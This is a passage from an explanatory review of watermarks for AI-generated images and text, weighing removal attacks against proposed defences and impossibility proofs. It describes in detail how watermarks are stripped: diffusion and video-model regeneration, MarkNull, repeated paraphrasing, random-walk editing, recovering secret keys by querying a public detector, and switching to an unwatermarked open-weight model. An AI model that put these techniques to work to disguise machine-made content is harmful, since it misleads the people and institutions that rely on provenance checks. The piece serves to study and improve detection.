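SynthID-Image matters more in practice than any of these research watermarks. By October 2025 Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames, and OpenAI adopted it in 2026. *SynthID-Image* gives detailed results for ordinary edits but far less on deliberate removal. It says Google tested the watermark against weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models such as autoencoders and ensured it survived, but it gives no detection rates. For stronger attacks, Google aimed to make large-scale removal too expensive without access to the system's internals. The paper calls perfect security impossible.

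Cao and colleagues took 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator, attacked each in nine ways, and then asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether it contained the watermark.

| Attack | SynthID watermarks removed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration with an autoencoder | 0 of 20 | 4.07 |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 20 of 20 | 3.66 |
| UnMarker | 20 of 20 | 2.86 |
| Next-frame regeneration | 20 of 20 | 1.21 |
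| MarkNull | 20 of 20 | 3.87 |

The other four attacks also removed all 20. The autoencoder result agrees with Google's statement about weak regeneration. It also shows that Gemini could recognise the watermark in these pictures, so its failures to find it after the other attacks can't simply be due to an unreliable check. Most importantly, ordinary diffusion regeneration, which researchers had described three years earlier, was enough to remove the watermark, although MarkNull did less damage to the pictures.

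Twenty images are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Even with 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Gemini gives a verdict rather than a score, and nobody outside Google knows the detector's false positive rate. A detector with a lower threshold might still have found some of the watermarks.

Google can improve the detector as new attacks appear, but it cannot change the watermark in pictures that people have already downloaded. Public access to the detector is another risk because attackers can use it to check their results. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) notes that Google already lets the public check images and has announced an interface for automated checks. An open-source project also approximates the detector.

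### Designing for regeneration

SERUM hides its signal in the starting noise. The developer draws one secret noise pattern and mixes it in equal parts with fresh noise for each picture, scaling the mixture to keep its variance normal. The developer then trains a neural network to recognise traces of the pattern in finished pictures. This avoids running the generation process in reverse, which is slower and adds errors.

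Kociszewski and colleagues tested SERUM and four other watermarks against attacks that its detector had not seen in training. They used 10,000 images for most attacks, half of them unmarked, and 2,000 for the last one. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Attack | SERUM | RingID | GaussMarker | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder regeneration | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 2.7% |
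| One light diffusion regeneration | 99.7% | 98.2% | 89.3% | 1.3% |
| Four light rounds | 99.4% | 84.1% | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| CtrlRegen, a guided regeneration | 99.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% | 0.9% |
| Two heavier rounds | 90.8% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| One heavier regeneration | 88.5% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Image-to-video | 58.2% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 1.6% |

Stable Signature, which works through a modified image decoder, was detected in little more than the 1% of images that a detector would flag by chance. RingID, GaussMarker and SERUM, which use the starting noise, survived light regeneration much better, as the theorem would suggest. But RingID and GaussMarker mostly failed under heavier noise, so hiding the signal in the composition is not enough by itself. SERUM did much better under heavier noise, but its detector missed about 40% of images after an image-to-video attack, which is too many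 for it to be reliable.

SERUM is robust but slightly lowers image quality. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the average rose from 17.9 without a watermark to 19.0 with one. A weaker pattern lowered quality less but made the watermark much more fragile. When the pattern supplied a tenth of the noise variance instead of half, the detector caught only 24% of rotated images. These tests used older Stable Diffusion models that produce small pictures.

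*WaveMark* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design, which stores 31 copies of each message bit in different parts of the starting noise and takes a majority vote. Several members of the team also developed the MarkNull attack. After that attack, the detector still read 88.7% of the bits correctly, above the 71.9% required for a match. After next-frame regeneration, it read only 54.2% correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

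Attacks based on video models are therefore the hardest for both designs to survive, and they also change the picture most. The result may be useless to someone who needs a particular image unaltered, but still good enough for someone who wants any convincing fake of the same scene. None of the other attacks targeted SERUM or WaveMark specifically. An attacker who knew how either watermark worked might remove it with less damage to the image.

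### A proof of security, within limits

Lee and Chang tried to rule out a whole class of attackers. They built on a watermark that uses a secret code to set the plus and minus signs of the starting noise. Without the key, nobody can distinguish these signs from random ones. But an attacker who knows that the detector reads signs can concentrate on the numbers closest to zero, because a small change is enough to flip their signs. An earlier defence applied a secret rotation to the noise so that attackers could not tell which directions mattered.

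Lee and Chang showed that an attacker could recover this rotation by repeatedly querying the detector. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, their simulation used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics processors. But the attacker has to do this only once, because the same rotation protects every picture. Their own scheme therefore combines a permanent secret rotation with a second one that changes with each picture and applies to half of the numbers.

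They prove that an efficient attacker who changes the starting noise by a total distance ε has essentially no better chance of success than someone who adds random noise of size √2 × ε. The factor of √2 is needed because the attacker might identify half of the hidden directions and concentrate the whole change there. This doubles the variance in each of those directions, which is equivalent to spreading random noise √2 times as large over all of them. The proof assumes that the underlying cryptographic components are secure.

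The guarantee covers only an attacker who submits all queries before receiving the picture to be cleaned and cannot adjust later queries based on earlier answers. Google faces a broader range of attackers, since someone with access to a public detector can alter a picture, check it and try again. Lee and Chang say that an attacker who adapts in this way could probably recover the permanent rotation too, and suggest that limits on queries would slow this down.

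The proof also measures changes to the starting noise, which are a poor guide to visible damage. A regeneration attack might change the estimated starting noise a lot and still leave a usable picture. The proof does not cover attacks that exploit errors in the detector's estimate of the starting noise.

In tests on 100 pictures, random noise of size 30 removed 8% of simple watermarks and 17% of those carrying a 512-bit message. Noise of that size is about a quarter of the typical length of the starting noise. The targeted sign-changing attack removed about as many, 8% and 19%. The watermark also survived standard diffusion regeneration at all three strengths Lee and Chang tried. They did not test it against next-frame or image-to-video attacks.

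## Arguments that robust watermarking is impossible, and the replies

An experiment can only show whether the watermarks it tests can be removed, so a new design might still survive. Several researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover every possible watermark or detector. The disputes are mostly about whether the proofs' assumptions hold for real texts and attackers, rather than about the mathematics.

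### A limit on every detector

The first of these proofs concerns AI-text detectors in general. Sadasivan and colleagues start from the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing. Any given set of texts has some probability of containing a piece of AI output and some probability of containing a piece of human writing, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

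A detector also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. Its true positive rate therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Adding up this best case over all thresholds gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2 the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing.

| TV between AI and human text | Highest AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
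|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve. They compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on, and the larger versions matched it more closely. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Merging tokens hides differences, so the true TV could be much larger. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text. Modern chatbots are trained further to give answers that people like, which may move their writing away from the human average.

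The bound does not rule out watermarks, because a watermark deliberately increases the distance between generated and human text. SynthID-Text output looks on average like the model's ordinary output to anyone without the key. A detector with the key compares human writing with text produced under that one key, and the two can be very far apart. For example, the green-list detector caught 99.4% of 200-token watermarked texts at a threshold that should flag 3 in 100,000 human ones. TV for those texts must have been at least 0.99, and at that distance the bound allows almost perfect detection.

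### The dilemma after paraphrasing

Sadasivan and colleagues then apply the same inequality to machine and human paraphrases of a watermarked passage. The share of machine paraphrases that a detector flags can exceed the share of human ones by at most the TV between the two. If TV is 0.1 and the detector flags 1% of the human paraphrases, it can flag at most 11% of the machine ones. To catch 80% of the machine paraphrases, it would have to flag at least 70% of the human ones. As the paraphraser imitates people more closely, TV falls, and so does the maximum share of machine paraphrases that a detector can catch without flagging more human ones.

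How much this matters depends on the total variation (TV) distance between paraphrased and human-written text, which is very hard to measure. For ordinary paraphrasers it can be large. After one round of paraphrasing with Dipper, the detector still caught 80.7% of passages at a 1% false positive rate, so the TV distance was at least about 0.80. Five rounds brought detection below 20%. The distance may have been small by then, but the result doesn't prove it, since a better detector might have caught more passages.

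The human versions in the inequality are also rewordings of the same passage. A person who rewords watermarked text may keep some of its phrases, as the graduate students in the earlier experiment did, so flagging the result is not clearly a mistake. The dilemma is most serious when the paraphraser writes like someone who never saw the watermarked text.

In *Fragile by Design*, Falahati and Golab treat paraphrasing as a game between the watermark's designer and an attacker. They prove that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible, and argue that watermarks remain fragile even when the paraphraser is imperfect.

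### Collecting more text

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied that the bound is too pessimistic when the detector can examine many texts from the same source. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and a single text is weak evidence. But a detector that counts the feature across 25 texts can catch about 40% of AI sources at a false positive rate of 1%, and with 100 texts about 96%. The green-list detector adds up weak evidence in the same way, but over tokens instead of texts.

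Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, give the general rule. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC))

Halving the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing quadruples the number of texts needed for detection, while raising the detection target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. Detection becomes impossible only if human and AI writing have exactly the same distribution. In experiments without a watermark, Chakraborty and colleagues raised detection performance from around 50% to 97% on two datasets by using more or longer samples.

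This rule assumes that the texts are independent and all come from the same source. A social media account run entirely by a bot might nearly meet both conditions. Posts that repeat one another add less evidence, so a second version of the rule requires more posts as the correlation between them rises. If the account's owner writes half the posts, they don't all come from the same source. The rule also doesn't help a teacher who has one 800-word essay and no way to get the 99 others it would need.

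Human and AI writing also change over time. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that people adapt to AI tools, and that an AI-written passage may pass through a human editor and then another model. It therefore replaces the two fixed distributions with two families of distributions. Even if one human distribution and one AI distribution are well separated, a detector may not work for the rest.

For watermarks, the reply helps only if some signal remains in each text after paraphrasing. If a tenth of the signal remains, for example, more text can compensate for the loss.

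### Strong watermarks and the random walk

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes the most general argument against watermarks themselves. It distinguishes strong watermarks, which no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without significant loss of quality, from weak ones, which have to survive only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. The paper's impossibility proof applies only to strong watermarks. Weak watermarks can still keep AI text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

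In this impossibility argument, the attacker has two tools. A quality oracle scores how well a response answers the prompt. A perturbation oracle makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and has at least some fixed chance of keeping the quality as high as before. The attacker changes the response repeatedly and undoes any change that makes it worse than the original, which produces a random walk through the set of good responses.

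If the walk can reach every good response from every other and doesn't get stuck in a cycle, its position eventually stops depending on where it began, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards reveals nothing about its original order. Mathematicians call this mixing. The starting text depended on the secret key, but the changes and the quality scores do not, so the final text is independent of the key. A detector therefore flags the final text no more often than its false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the attacker escapes about 99% of the time.

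The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the developer used. But the simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half this success rate, because it assumes the walk is well-behaved only for responses of at least median quality. Guaranteeing close to the full rate requires assuming this for almost all responses.

The final text must match the original's quality but can differ in meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attack succeeds with any essay that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points. That may suit a student, but not someone who needs to pass on particular facts. Not having to preserve meaning also makes the task easier than in the paraphrasing attacks described earlier.

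Zhang and colleagues argue that a designer cannot easily prevent the attack by making good responses harder to reach. A watermark needs many acceptable responses to choose between, and the attacker can move between those same responses. If a sum has only one correct answer in one correct format, the attacker cannot change it, but the developer cannot watermark it either. However, exploring a large set of good responses might still take an impractical number of steps. The theorem relates the attacker's work to this number, called the mixing time, but does not show that it is small.

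They also expect better models to help attackers, partly because judging a response should be no harder than writing one. A user could add conditions to a request until only one good response remained, which would leave no room for a watermark, but each added condition makes it harder for the model to find that response.

### Testing the random walk

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, which wrote 200-token continuations of news articles. A weaker model generated the changes, and other models filtered out those that lowered the quality. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared the results with the originals.

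| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list scheme | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| Unigram, which uses one fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
| EXP, a distortion-free scheme | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

The averages after the attack are far below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend for the green-list scheme. For that scheme, z kept rising as untouched texts got longer but levelled off for attacked ones, so longer texts would not reliably offset the attack.

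The loss of quality looks small partly because the scoring understates it. GPT-4 gave −1 when it strongly preferred the original, +1 when it strongly preferred the attacked text, and 0 otherwise, so an attacked text that it consistently judged slightly worse would score 0. Zhang and colleagues also averaged quality only over texts whose watermark had been removed.

A control experiment showed that the attacker had not simply replaced the text with a good model's writing. When the weaker model wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 rated the watermarked text much better every time. But the judges that guided the attack included GPT-3.5, which was more capable than Llama 2 7B, so the experiment is weaker evidence that someone with only less capable models could do the same.

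Zhang and colleagues also attacked two image watermarks by repeatedly repainting small squares of each picture. The average p-value, which is the chance that an unwatermarked picture would match the watermark at least as well, rose from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for Stable Diffusion's default watermark and from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature. GPT-4 scored the attacked pictures at −0.138 and −0.088, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the generators. The results add little in practice, since ordinary regeneration removes both watermarks more simply. The experiment did not include a watermark in the starting noise, which would have been a harder test.

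### Slow mixing and unreliable judges

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles of about 650 words each. A third carried the green-list watermark, and the rest carried SIR or Adaptive, two schemes that take meaning into account. The attacks used seven kinds of change, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole text.

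To test mixing, the researchers took two original responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which one the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 70B passed 98.8% of 4,555 tests, each of which required correct answers at about ten points along the walk. Two stronger models resolved the remaining cases. The strongest model identified every origin even after 500 sentence-level changes to especially similar texts.

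This is convincing evidence that the walks had not mixed. Mixing guarantees removal, but a watermark can vanish long before the walk mixes. After 108 sentence-level changes, one essay on space exploration still ended its argument with the same material on NASA's Artemis programme, which made its origin obvious to a human reader. A green-list detector ignores such content and only counts tokens. In the same study, sentence-level changes removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, although the origin of every text remained identifiable.

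Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the walk can reach every good response. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits would probably produce some incoherent intermediate stories, which the quality check would reject. This shouldn't matter for most text watermarks, because the attacker can keep the plot and change only the words. It would matter for a watermark that influenced the plot, much as watermarks in the starting noise influence a picture's composition.

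The objection about quality is stronger. The researchers collected 795 human comparisons between altered texts and their originals, and used them to train and test automatic judges. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77%. It was too expensive for long attacks, so they used one that scored 70%. People agreed with only 66% of that judge's approvals.

On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts. Ten volunteers then reviewed 289 successful results and found 40% of them at least as good as the original. Adjusting each attack's success rate for this review lowered the average to 10%.

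That average covers 21 combinations of watermark and attack, including single-word changes that almost never worked. A real attacker would choose a better method. These were the most successful attacks on each watermark after human review:

| Watermark, as labelled in the results | Kind of change | Watermark removed | Removed without loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | Rewriting sentences | 75% | 49% |
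| KGW (green-list) | Replacing short phrases | 32% | 23% |
| Adaptive | Paraphrasing with Dipper | 45% | 18% |

The first two labels appear to be swapped. The scheme labelled SIR starts with an average score of 5.3, which the paper's dataset description gives for the green-list scheme. Its scores on unwatermarked text also have a standard deviation close to 1, as z-scores should. The 49% is therefore probably for the green-list watermark. It depends on only 20 reviewed texts, 13 of which passed, so the true figure could plausibly be between 30% and 63%.

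Adaptive was the most robust of the three, but its outputs averaged 16 grammar errors before any attack, compared with fewer than four in the same model's unwatermarked text.

The detection threshold also favoured the watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the score fell within two standard deviations of the unwatermarked average, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.3%. With a threshold set for a lower false positive rate, more of the attacked texts would escape detection. But an attacker without access to the detector cannot tell when the watermark is gone, and may stop too early or spoil the text by continuing.

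Harel-Canada and colleagues used judges and rewriting models from 2024 or earlier, and they acknowledge that better ones could make the attack practical. Their results are also weak evidence of how well watermarks survive a single paraphrase by a strong model. Their whole-text rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B removed the watermark from 1% to 14% of texts, but each rewrite changed only about 140 words on average. Luan and colleagues later found that none of six watermarks stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing by GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker with a model like that has little reason to attempt hundreds of small random changes.

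### Avoiding the watermark altogether

Both sides assume that the attacker's own models are weaker than the watermarked one. Otherwise the attacker could simply use one of them to write a new response. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major models use it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The software that samples each token also embeds the text watermarks in this debate, so a user who controls that software can leave the watermark out. The European marking duty applies to providers, but it cannot physically stop a user from changing the software.

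An attacker loses something by switching to an unwatermarked model only if the watermarked one does the job noticeably better. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the watermarked model may be more powerful or have had extra training for a particular application, but few school essays or fake news stories need the newest model.

Someone who needs the newest model can use it for the difficult work and have an open-weight model reword the answer. Removal also matters to people who want to keep a particular watermarked text or picture they already have, and to those whose school or employer provides only a watermarked system. Many other users will copy their usual chatbot's output unchanged, and even a weak watermark is detectable there if the passage is long enough.
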